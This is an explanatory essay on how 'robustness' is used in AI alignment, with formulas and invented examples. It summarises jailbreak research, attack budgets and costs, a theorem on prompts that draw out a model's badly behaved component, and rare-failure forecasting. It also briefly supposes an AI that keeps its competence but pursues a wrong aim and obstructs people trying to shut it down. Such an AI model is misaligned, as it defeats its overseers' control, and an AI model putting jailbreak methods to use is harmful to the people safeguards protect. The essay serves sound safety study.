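# Six meanings of robustness in AI alignment arguments, and what follows from one to another

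## What a claim of robustness has to specify

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when its conditions change. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, use the word for at least six things. They may mean that a system holds up against inputs designed to break it (adversarial inputs), in situations unlike those of its training (distribution shift), when a process selects strongly for a high score on an imperfect measure (optimization pressure), or as the system and its successors become more able (growth in capability). They may also mean that the system's behaviour survives further training (fine-tuning), or that its values survive its own examination of them (reflection).

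Arguments about advanced AI often shift from one of these meanings to another. For example, an author might observe that users can trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice and conclude that the chatbots have the wrong values. To judge that inference, a reader has to know what each claim of robustness means.

In machine learning, a program extracts a rule, called the *model*, from data. A current model consists of a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how bad an output is (for instance, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one). The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training examples come from and how often each situation occurs. In *reinforcement learning*, the model takes actions, and training adjusts the weights to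 raise the *reward*, a number the model receives for those actions. The model's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Fine-tuning* changes a trained model's weights by training it further. A model is *aligned* if it has the intended aims, however well or badly it can pursue them.

Most formal definitions of robustness were developed for image classifiers, where every input has a right answer. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) collected 144 papers on testing machine learning systems, of which about 120 dealt with learning from labelled examples and one with reinforcement learning. The definitions can be applied to alignment, but they fit imperfectly.

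### The four parts of a claim

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) argues that robustness in machine learning is a relation, whereas in everyday speech "robust" describes a single thing, such as a coffee machine. A claim of robustness in machine learning therefore has to specify four terms. The *target* is what has to stay stable, and the *modifier* is what changes. The *domain* is the range of changes to the modifier that count, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. Formally, the target is robust if, for every value *m* in the domain, setting the modifier to *m* moves the target by no more than the tolerance.

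People who write standards and audits have reached much the same conclusion. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, separate "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". They point out that even specifying "of what" involves choosing which errors matter most. For a filter that shows videos to children, letting a harmful video through is much worse than hiding a harmless one, while a shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector if it catches most thieves. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define a *robustness claim* as an assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions and by stated criteria. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy under random noise of a given severity. Blur, fog and changes in lighting each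 need a separate test, because evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to the others.

For alignment, a claim of robustness must also specify who or what picks the change. Freiesleben and Grote's formula ranges over *every* change in the domain, so it assumes the worst case. But it matters greatly whether a damaging input turns up by accident or because somebody spent a week looking for it. A complete claim therefore names the *property* that must persist, the *change set*, the *selection rule* that picks a change from that set, and the *tolerance*. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, reaches a similar list from geometry, with a task state that the system must not leave, a measure of a disturbance's size, and a mechanism that determines which disturbances can occur.

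### Average case and worst case

The four parts fit into one formula. Let *M* be the model, *C* the change set, and *L(M, c)* how much of the property is lost under the change *c*, with zero for no loss. Let *μ* be a probability distribution over *C*, which gives how often each change comes up, and let *q* be a number from 1 upward, which sets how heavily the bad changes weigh. With tolerance *τ*, the claim is

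$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mu}\left[L(M,c)^{q}\right]\right)^{1/q}\;\le\;\tau .$$

The expression takes the loss under each change, raises it to the power *q*, averages the results over the changes, and takes the *q*-th root. It adapts one that Rice, Bair and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021). At *q* = 1 it is the average loss. As *q* grows without limit, it approaches the largest loss that any change in the set produces, ignoring changes of probability zero.

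Suppose the change set holds 1,000 equally likely prompts and a chat model gives dangerous help on exactly one of them, so the loss is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. At *q* = 1 the score is the average loss, 0.001. It is about 0.03 at *q* = 2 and about 0.5 at *q* = 10, and it approaches 1 as *q* grows. With a tolerance of 0.01, the same model on the same prompts is robust at *q* = 1 but not at any *q* from 2 upward.

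Rice and colleagues wanted the middle of this scale because both ends can mislead. If the change is random noise of unbounded size, the worst case is meaningless, since some draw will wreck any picture; but random draws rarely include the small, damaging changes that an attacker would find. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) also aim for the middle, but they discard the worst fraction *ρ* of changes around each input and take the largest loss among the rest, so they require robustness to most changes instead of all. They do this because training against the very worst changes lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a few rare changes may account for most of the drop. This seems sensible for weather and camera noise. It is much less reassuring when people are searching for damaging changes, because a jailbreak (an input that gets a chat model to do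 what it should refuse) may well lie inside the discarded fraction, and the attacker needs only one.

Published figures are seldom purely average-case or purely worst-case. The standard adversarial measure, which Robey and colleagues write out, is the average, over randomly drawn ordinary inputs, of the effect of the worst small change to each. Testers usually can't compute that worst change for a neural network, so they report the worst one they found. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) therefore treats the success rate of an attack program as a tool for estimating robustness, not as robustness itself. The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst case found, and may be far worse.

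Two of the selection rules in alignment arguments need one more adjustment because their distribution *μ* depends on the selector. An optimizer picks outcomes with a high score on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It does not select for loss directly, and damage appears where the proxy differs from what people want. An agent that revises its own values uses those same values to pick the changes. In both cases one can keep *q* = 1 and let *μ* describe the changes that the optimizer or the agent chooses.

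By the formula, if the largest loss over a change set is within the tolerance, then so is the loss under any selection rule over the same set, because no weighted average exceeds the maximum. But worst-case claims are hard to satisfy, as Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proved for one version. In that version, a behaviour is robust if, whenever the model shows it on a realistic input, the model also shows it on every realistic input within a fixed distance. If a chain of small steps connects every realistic input to every other, then only behaviours that the model shows always or never can be robust. A model that robustly refuses at the start of a chain must also refuse one step on, and so by repetition everywhere. A chat model that answers questions about household cleaning and refuses questions about nerve gas therefore cannot refuse robustly in this sense if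 small rewordings lead from one to the other, because at least one rewording must switch the model between answering and refusing. Hornischer suggests either letting the distance vary from input to input, which looks too weak, or making the requirement probabilistic, which looks more promising.

### Six senses in one scheme

| Sense | Change set | Property that must persist | Selection rule | Usual measure, to compare with a tolerance |
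|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Inputs an attacker can submit, e.g. all prompts below some length | Correct answers, or refusal of harmful requests | An adversary searches for failure | Share of attacks that succeed, for a stated search effort |
| Distribution shift | Situations that differ from those of training | Competence, or the intended aim | Chance, or the ordinary course of events | Drop in average performance between old and new situations |
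| Optimization pressure | The outcomes or outputs under comparison | Agreement between the proxy and what people want | An optimizer takes what scores highest on the proxy | True value as the number of candidates grows |
| Growth in capability | More able versions or successors of the system | A safety property, or the success of a safety method | Developers, or the system if it improves itself | The same test at successive levels of ability |
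| Fine-tuning | Training runs below some number of steps | Refusals, aims or other trained behaviour | A developer, a customer or an attacker | Behaviour after a stated amount of further training |
| Reflection | Revisions an agent could make to its values or decision rules | Those values or rules | The agent itself | No standard test; mostly argument and proof |

The rows differ in what the claim is about as well as in the kind of change. Under optimization pressure, a relation between two quantities has to hold, and the weak point may be the *grader*, the part of a system or of its training that scores plans or outputs. Under growth in capability (which Scott Garrabrant calls robustness to scale), the later system may be a different model, so the claim is about a method. Under fine-tuning, the change happens inside the model. Hornischer covers this case by treating the weights and the input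 as a pair that varies, and requiring the same behaviour under similar weights as well as similar inputs.

### One model, six tests

Suppose a developer trains a chat model to give no usable help with serious harm, and sets the tolerance at 1% of cases. The model gives usable help with 0.2% of 10,000 harmful requests drawn at random from all those that users send. The developer then runs six further tests. All the figures in this example are invented.

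| Test | Usable help given (invented) | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs: 20 paid attackers get 200 tries at each of 100 harmful requests | 31 of the 100 requests | No |
| Distribution shift: harmful requests in languages and formats rare in training, from people not trying to defeat the model | 0.6% of requests | Yes |
| Optimization pressure: the model drafts 256 answers to each harmful request, and a grader trained on users' ratings picks the top one | 4% of requests | No |
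| Growth in capability: the same training method on a model with ten times the computing power | 0.4% of requests | Yes |
| Fine-tuning: 500 further training steps on harmless customer-service conversations | 7% of requests | No |
| Reflection: in 200 trials the model reviews its own written rules on harm, and its revision takes effect | Revised rules permit help in 1 trial (0.5%) | Yes |

The model passes three tests and fails three, and none of these results contradict each other. The 0.2% and 31% figures may even cover the same change set, all prompts below some length, and differ only in the selection rule. The 0.2% and 7% figures come from the same requests but different weights. The question of whether the model is robust "overall" has no answer, though there may be a good answer to whether it is fit for a particular use. That also depends on the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote remark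 that a model which supports clinical decisions needs a much tighter tolerance than one which catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

A model that refuses every request would score a perfect zero on the adversarial test. Tibo and colleagues likewise postulate that a classifier that gives every input the same label is as robust as a classifier can be. Robustness in their sense depends on whether the output stays the same when the input changes, regardless of whether the output is correct.

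### Robust competence, robust aims

More robustness can make matters worse when the property that persists is a bad one. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note that came out of joint work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger, applies this idea to "mesa-optimisers", trained models that search for actions that serve some objective. Training selects such a model because it does well by the objective the developers set, so in familiar situations it should act both competently and as intended. In unfamiliar situations it can stop acting competently, or it can competently pursue an objective the developers never intended. Later experimenters studied the second failure as goal misgeneralization.

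Mikulik proposed measuring robustness along two axes: *capability robustness*, or whether an agent stays competent in new situations, and *goal robustness* (which Mikulik calls "alignment"), or whether it keeps the intended aim. An agent that loses its competence in an unfamiliar environment mostly stops achieving things, but one that stays competent and loses the intended aim may, among other things, obstruct people who try to shut it down. People should therefore prefer that some systems become completely confused in new situations rather than stay competent.

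A little arithmetic shows when. Let *c* be the chance that competence survives in a new situation and *g* the chance that the aim does, and treat the two as independent. Let success be worth 1, a breakdown cost *B*, and competent pursuit of a wrong aim cost *D*. The expected value is

$$c\,g \;-\; c\,(1-g)\,D \;-\; (1-c)\,B ,$$

and it rises with *c* only if *g* + *B* is greater than (1 − *g*)*D*. With *g* = 0.9 and *B* = 1, the break-even point is *D* = 19. So for a system whose aims survive nine times out of ten, more capability robustness does net harm once a competent wrong aim is more than 19 times as bad as success is good. For a vacuum cleaner that is hard to imagine. For a system with control of weapons or infrastructure it is easy.

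A serious objection to the split came up in the comments on *2-D Robustness*. One reader asked for a capability failure that was not also a failure of the objective. Another offered a classifier that mislabels a doctored picture of a panda. It has no inner search or hidden aim, so only its competence can have failed. The first reader asked why this was not a failure of the objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. A better candidate was a robot that plans by search and does badly in a new setting because the search is too hard for it. Even there, one can construct a reward that exactly the robot's clumsy movements would maximise, and describe the robot as a perfect planner with a peculiar goal. A result by Armstrong and Mindermann, cited in the same thread, shows more generally that observed behaviour cannot be divided into a goal and a level of competence without further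 assumptions. If one assumes that every agent plans perfectly, no agent fails at its own goal, and capability robustness holds for everything by definition.

The reply in the thread was that people usually have more evidence than behaviour alone. They can often tell a colleague who blunders from one who works against them. With a model, researchers can change the prompt or fine-tune it a little, and if that restores good performance, the model was probably already competent. This seems right within limits. Goals still can't be inferred from behaviour alone, but the distinction is usable where other evidence exists. Some cases in between will be unclear. The objection also undermines a measurement that another commenter proposed, which was to infer the reward from the agent's behaviour in the new setting, train a fresh system until it does equally well by that reward, and count the training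 steps. Inferring the reward already requires an assumption about how well the agent plans. Mikulik conceded that neither axis yet had an obvious measure. Anyone who claims goal robustness should therefore state, as part of defining the property, how they tell a wrong goal from a failed attempt at the right one.

### How the word came to cover so much

Researchers in statistics, optimization, signal processing and machine learning discuss robustness separately. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) draws on all four fields and proposes a common core: performance may change by at most a fixed multiple of the error in the assumptions. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) recounts how work on spam filters and intrusion detection later added an opponent who adapts.

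In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) started from 35,800 papers, summarized 380 of them, and judged the notion of robustness "ill-defined". The general definition they found in the literature concerns errors in a model's parameters (its weights), but the two main branches of research, adversarial and natural robustness, both concern inputs. A year later, Freiesleben and Grote noted that the word does not appear in the index of any of three standard textbooks.

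Surveys of language models have since broadened the term further. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats attacks, noisy prompts, long inputs, efficient fine-tuning and hallucination all as robustness topics. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) includes adherence to intended behaviour in its definition, with safety and fairness among the examples, which makes much of alignment a special case of robustness. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) still limits the word to predictive performance under specified changes in input data.

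Law and policy have had a similar effect. A European expert group named "lawful", "ethical" and "robust" as the three marks of trustworthy AI, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. Tamponi and colleagues complain that the Act supplies no metrics or thresholds, and that the one European standard adopted so far describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system could do. Alignment researchers also use the word broadly. In one common breakdown, the task is to get the wanted behaviour in training and then keep behaviour acceptable everywhere else, and "robustness" refers to the whole second part.

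Freiesleben and Grote attribute this variety of meanings to people wanting robustness for different purposes: attacks matter for a self-driving car but hardly at all for an epidemiologist's forecast. They reject two other explanations, that the word is a loose label for unrelated things and that robustness reduces to other concepts such as generalization, the ability to do well on new data of the same kind. They base these conclusions on a single definition, which they say covers the varieties they examine.

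Their definition can be stretched to cover most of the six senses here, though reflection fits awkwardly. The definition requires the modifier to come before the target in the process that builds and deploys a model, and an agent that rewrites its own values is both modifier and target. But the fact that two claims are both robustness claims is no reason to think that one is evidence for the other. "Taller than" and "older than" also share a form, but inferring a person's age from their height requires some knowledge of how people grow.

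### The missing premise

The word "robust" invites a particular kind of error. An argument starts from the premise that a system keeps one property, within some tolerance, under one change set and one selection rule. It concludes that the system keeps that property, or another one, under a different change set or selection rule. Because both claims use the word "robust", it is easy to miss that they are different. The inference needs a *bridge premise*, an extra assumption about the world or the system that connects the two claims. Inferences from one claim of fragility to another also need one.

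Sometimes a whole community leaves the premise unstated. The research nonprofit FAR.AI wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that people in AI safety had often assumed that adversarial robustness would be solved naturally. If they thought that greater capability would make systems resist attack, they needed a premise about how training for capability affects the way systems handle the rare inputs that attackers look for. FAR.AI held that even the most advanced systems at the time were still vulnerable.

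Bridge premises can also be exact, and even provable. Tibo and colleagues show how to infer a classifier's accuracy from its stability. Suppose a classifier is right on a fraction *α* of ordinary inputs, and a random change to the input leaves its answer unchanged with probability 1 − *δ*. We can't yet infer anything about accuracy after the change, because the change may have altered the right answer. Enough distortion, for example, turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8. If we also assume that the change alters the right answer with probability at most *ε*, accuracy after the change is at least *α* − *ε* − *δ*. So if the classifier is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, its answer changes 2% of the time, and the right answer changes at most 1% of the time, its accuracy after the change is at least 92%.

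For the invented chat model, the failure rate on random requests can similarly limit an attacker's chance of success. The model gives usable help with 0.2% of harmful requests drawn at random. If an attacker can do no better than draw requests at random from the same pool, and stops after five, the chance that any of them works is at most five times 0.2%, or 1%, which equals the tolerance. The 20 paid attackers break both conditions, since they choose their wording and have 200 tries at each request.

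## Robustness to adversarial inputs

In the strictest sense, a system is robust to adversarial inputs if even a perfect search would turn up nothing worse than the tolerance. Let *A* be the set of inputs an attacker may submit, and *L(M, x)* the loss when the model *M* receives the input *x*. The claim is then

$$\max_{x\in A} L(M,x)\;\le\;\tau .$$

Real attackers search only part of *A*. Their *attack budget* sets how far an input may depart from an ordinary one, how many tries they get, how much time and money they can spend, and whether they can read the model's weights. The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which they cause a failure within that budget, so it means very little unless the budget is also stated.

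### Small changes to images

By 2004 people were studying how to get spam past filters. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and others showed that well-chosen changes too small for a person to notice make image classifiers give wrong labels. In a common version of the problem, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so *A* is the set of all images within that limit of the original.

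A very simple classifier shows how such small changes add up. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight *w*ᵢ, sums the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most *ε* can change the total by at most *ε* Σ|*w*ᵢ|, by moving every pixel in the direction that pushes the total toward the wrong answer. With 150,000 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, weights with an average absolute value of 0.001, and *ε* = 8/255, the total can change by about 4.7. The attacker can therefore flip the label of a cat picture that scores 4, if its pixel values have enough room to move within the scale, but not one that scores 5.

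The result for the picture that scores 5 is a *certificate*, a proof that no input in the allowed set causes a failure. For deep networks, a simple sum is not enough to find the worst case. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that finding it exactly is NP-hard in most practical settings, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Researchers instead bound the worst-case loss, using attacks for the lower bound and certificates for the upper bound. If attacks make a classifier fail on 40% of test images, and certificates rule out failure on another 35%, the worst-case error is between 40% and 65%.

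*Tested* robustness is measured only by the attacks tried, so any error in it can only be an overestimate. Schwinn and colleagues report that most defences proposed over a decade failed when other researchers evaluated them, often with attacks that already existed when the defence was published. *Certified* robustness does not have this weakness, but most certification methods either do not scale to large datasets or need much more computation, and language models make both problems worse.

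### Almost any text

The limit on distance makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the classifier should answer "dog". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that jailbreaks have no such natural limit. A chat model should not give working instructions for a nerve agent whatever the prompt, so *A* becomes nearly every text the model can take in. Some prompts must still be excluded, though nobody has a general rule for which ones. For example, a prompt that supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it produces harmful text without revealing any weakness.

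The loss is also harder to define. A chat model picks its words partly at random, so the natural quantity is *p(x)*, the probability that its reply to the prompt *x* is harmful. In most tests, the *judge* that decides whether a reply is harmful is another language model. Schwinn and colleagues cite work in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing. Small errors matter a lot when real successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks truly succeed, and the judge identifies all of them but also flags 5% of the other 980. The reported success rate is then 6.9% instead of 2%, and about seven in ten of the reported successes are false. Judges can also miss real successes. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence that filters outputs with a model much like the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still let through whatever the judge misses.

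Searching for adversarial inputs is also harder in text, because a program can't change a word slightly the way it can brighten a pixel slightly. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and others tested attack programs on cases where brute force had already shown that a successful input existed, and the programs mostly failed to find it. When a model also accepted images, attacks through the image worked easily. An attack program's failure is therefore weak evidence that a language model is robust. Rando and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues both report that human experts still found better jailbreaks than programs did.

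### Existence, cost and motive

The statement "users can jailbreak this model" combines three claims: that a jailbreaking input exists, that someone can find one with a given amount of effort, and that someone will make that effort. Each claim needs its own evidence. Every system with a password has an input that opens it, but people still rely on passwords because guessing them takes too much effort.

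The best-known theorem in this area concerns existence. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some kind of behaviour. They treat the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of two sources,

$$P=\alpha P_{-}+(1-\alpha)P_{+},$$

where *P*₋ behaves badly and its share *α*, before any prompt, may be tiny but is not zero. They then assume that the bad source stays bad, so that after every possible prompt its next sentence has an expected score of at most *γ*, a negative number. They also assume that the sources stay distinguishable. As the bad source keeps writing, each new sentence must on average be more probable under *P*₋ than under *P*₊, by more than *β* on a logarithmic scale.

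Under these assumptions a prompt works like evidence about which source is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad source after a prompt *s* are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)} .$$

For some prompt of *n* sentences the second fraction is at least e^(*βn*), so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, however small *α* is. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any *ε* > 0 there is a prompt of length

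$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the model's expected score below *γ* + *ε*.

The prompts can be short. For models of the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/*α*) at between 18 and 30 and *β* at between 5 and 20. They used fine-tuned models as stand-ins for the two sources because there is no natural way to extract the real ones. With log(1/*α*) = 20, which makes the bad source's share about two in a billion, *β* = 5 and *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. If the developer has the model draft 256 replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only about one more sentence. In an experiment on a Llama 2 chat model, text sampled from a badly behaved version made the model misbehave within a few sentences.

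The theorem applies only when some part of a model's output stays bad sentence after sentence. It does not prove that, for any behaviour with a nonzero probability, some prompt brings that probability as close to 1 as one likes. That stronger claim is false in general. For example, if a program ignores its prompt and gives a harmful reply at random once in 1,000 times, no prompt can change that probability. The theorem does not cover this program because its output has no such part. One participant in an online discussion of jailbreaks wrote that the paper proves the stronger claim, but withdrew the statement after rereading the paper. The abstract's wording makes this mistake easy, since it refers to any behaviour with a finite probability and to a probability that increases with the length of the prompt.

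Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only an average score. If 60% of the bad source's sentences score −1 and the rest score +1, *γ* is −0.2. The theorem then guarantees a prompt under which the model misbehaves about 60% of the time, which is a serious failure rate but well short of near-certainty.

The assumption that the bad source stays bad after *every* prompt seems the strongest. Developers can also try to make the assumptions false. A filter that blocks every output of some kind reduces the probability of such outputs to zero, and a limit on prompt length may rule out the prompts that the theorem guarantees. Finding such a prompt may also be hard, because the proof builds it by sampling from the bad source, which an attacker normally can't do. However, the Llama experiment suggests that an imitation of that source may be good enough.

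### What a jailbreak costs

Attempts to break real systems provide evidence of how much effort an attack takes. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have found a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system whose safeguards they tested. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one system, while breaking the other required a new attack and took over 7 hours, about 40 times the effort.

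Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend unusually well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that attacks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A model's general ability explained hardly any of the variation in resistance, but the effort the company had put into its defences mattered a great deal.

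By 2026 the best-defended systems were considerably harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated what an attacker would have to pay to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 would cost less than $300, and only $24 in the area where Grok was weakest. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

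Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead measures the chance that a model breaks within one attempt. In November 2026 the figures for help with chemical weapons were 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates can't be used to calculate the chance of a break within 50 attempts, because attempts are not independent. One attack may work nearly always and another never. For a model with a 1.4% rate, assuming independence would give a chance of about half, but the true figure could be well above or below that. A model with a low rate per attempt may therefore still be easy to jailbreak for somebody who knows the right attack.

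Rando and colleagues doubt that numbers like these can establish progress against the worst case. They accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but argue that most models still produce harmful text under attack and that worst-case security has barely improved. Companies update closed models without announcing it, so other researchers often cannot repeat a test. Schwinn and colleagues add that researchers can no longer check an evaluation by removing all limits on the attacker. On image models, an attack with no limits should always succeed, so a failure means the evaluation is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limits and no defences, so a failure is weak evidence about either the defence or the test. Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to study narrower problems on open models, with separate scores for separate harms. Rando and colleagues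 discuss the reply that the image problems were always toy problems and that the field has simply moved on to real ones.

The two papers make a strong case that nobody knows the true worst case of a large chat model, but they give weaker grounds for dismissing the rise in the effort attacks require. Every successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort needed for the easiest one, and a cleverer attacker might have needed ten minutes where the institute's expert needed seven hours. Still, only a large error could explain a 40-fold difference between tests by the same institute in the same category. It seems that bad inputs still exist for nearly every system, and that finding them has become much harder where companies have invested in defence. However, two systems in one category are a weak basis for generalising.

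The price also affects whether anybody will look for a jailbreak. A price of $24 would deter almost no one who wants help with an attack, while $14,000 would stop most casual users but not a government or a well-funded group. Once somebody has found a jailbreak, others can copy it for free, so the relevant price may be what the most skilled person willing to publish would have to spend. In the case of the system that was broken in 10 minutes, somebody had already found the weakness and made it public. A company can patch such a weakness in a model it hosts, but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

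Jailbreaks also differ in how much they help the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading them by capability gained, scope, and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). This would improve on success rates that count a rude poem and a usable weapon design as one failure each.

### When one failure is too many

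A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, does not always have to show that the system behaves well on worst-case inputs. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described a *low-stakes* setting, in which no small number of decisions matters much and people care only about average performance over many decisions. Developers can then keep training the system on the inputs it receives in use and correct mistakes before the damage adds up.

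Suppose a shop's chat assistant wrongly grants a refund once in a million conversations, and each mistake costs $50. Over ten million conversations, the shop should expect ten mistakes and a loss of $500. At least one mistake is almost certain (the chance is above 99.99%), but this hardly matters. If the mistake instead gave a capable group the missing step in making a weapon, the same near-certainty would be unacceptable, since nobody can take the information back.

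An adversary can undermine the low-stakes argument even when each failure does little harm. A customer who discovers a wording that produces refunds will use it again and tell other people, and the rate of one in a million no longer applies. The average has to be taken over the conversations the system actually receives, including those from people exploiting it. So a low-stakes safety case needs evidence that the developer will notice failures and fix them faster than they spread.

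High-stakes cases need more, but they rarely need robustness to every possible text input. It would be enough to show that nobody with a motive can find a damaging input using the resources they would be willing to commit. Even this weaker standard is hard to meet, and authorities may not agree on it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak and later reversed the decision, according to the security company F5 (2026). The next month, FAR.AI tested four models and ranked Claude Fable 5 among the two hardest to break.

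Some rare failures need no clever attacker, only a very large number of users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict these from a small test. Counting harmful replies is no use if the test contains none, so they estimate *p(x)* for every test prompt, which can be above zero even when the model nearly always refuses. They then look at how the most dangerous prompts get worse as the sample grows. Let *Q(n)* be the value of *p(x)* that only one prompt in *n* reaches. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for large *n*,

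$$-\log Q(n)\;=\;c\,n^{-k},$$

where *c* and *k* are constants that Jones and colleagues fit to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 gets one once in 1,000 tries (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3, and under the formula it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore succeed about 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. A developer who tested only 1,000 prompts, with one reply to each, would quite possibly have seen no failures.

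To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across their tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the usefulness of whole replies. In a smaller test with whole replies, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. Jones and colleagues also found that many small probabilities can add up to a high chance of at least one failure, even when no single prompt reliably causes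 one.

The forecast uses measurements from ordinary sampling to predict rare failures, and it relies on two premises. The first is that the formula still holds beyond the test, which Jones and colleagues checked for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger. The second is that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They did not test this second premise, and they note that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model's behaviour. The forecast therefore gives no upper bound on the failures that an attacker who learns from each refusal will find.

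## Robustness to distribution shift

Distribution shifts come about in the ordinary course of events, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or users bring up a topic that hardly existed a year earlier. Let *P* be the training distribution, *Q* the new one, and *L(M, x)* the loss of the model *M* in the situation *x*. The model is robust to the shift, within the tolerance *τ*, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[L(M,x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[L(M,x)\right]\;\le\;\tau .$$

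Both terms are averages. If a model gets 98% of questions right on fresh examples from *P* and 96% on examples from *Q*, its accuracy drops by only two percentage points under the shift, but someone who searches may still find thousands of questions that it gets wrong.

How much a shift can hurt depends on how much more common it makes the cases a model handles badly. If no situation is more than *k* times as common under the new distribution *Q* as under the training distribution *P*, the expected loss under *Q* is at most *k* times the expected loss under *P*. If *k* is 3, a model with a 2% error rate under *P* has an error rate of at most 6% under *Q*. An adversary can submit the same very rare input every time, which makes *k* enormous and the bound useless. The bound is also useless for situations that never occur under *P*.

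It also assumes that the right answer in each situation stays the same. *Robustness in Large Language Models* distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. After an election, the same question about who is prime minister may have a new right answer.

### Accuracy on the line

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and others built a new test set for ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classifiers, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, but those that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. *Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller and others, 2021) found the same pattern under many other shifts, including changes in satellite images and wildlife photographs. Plotting each model's accuracy on new data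 against its accuracy on old data, with suitably rescaled axes, often gives points close to a straight line. Some shifts were exceptions, such as the one between tissue images from different hospitals.

Where the line holds, a good score on new data may only show that a model is good in general. To separate the two, Rohan Taori and others (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined *effective robustness* as

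$$\rho(M)=\mathrm{acc}_Q(M)-\beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_P(M)\right),$$

where acc is accuracy and *β* is the accuracy on new data that the line predicts for a model with that accuracy on old data.

Suppose the line predicts 67% on new data for a model that scores 80% on old data, and 79% for one that scores 90%. Model A scores 80% on old data and 75% on new data, so its effective robustness is 8 points. Model B scores 90% and 79%, so its effective robustness is zero. B loses 11 points to the shift and A loses only 5, but B still gets more of the new cases right. A buyer should therefore take B, although a researcher who wants to know how to reduce the damage from a shift should study A.

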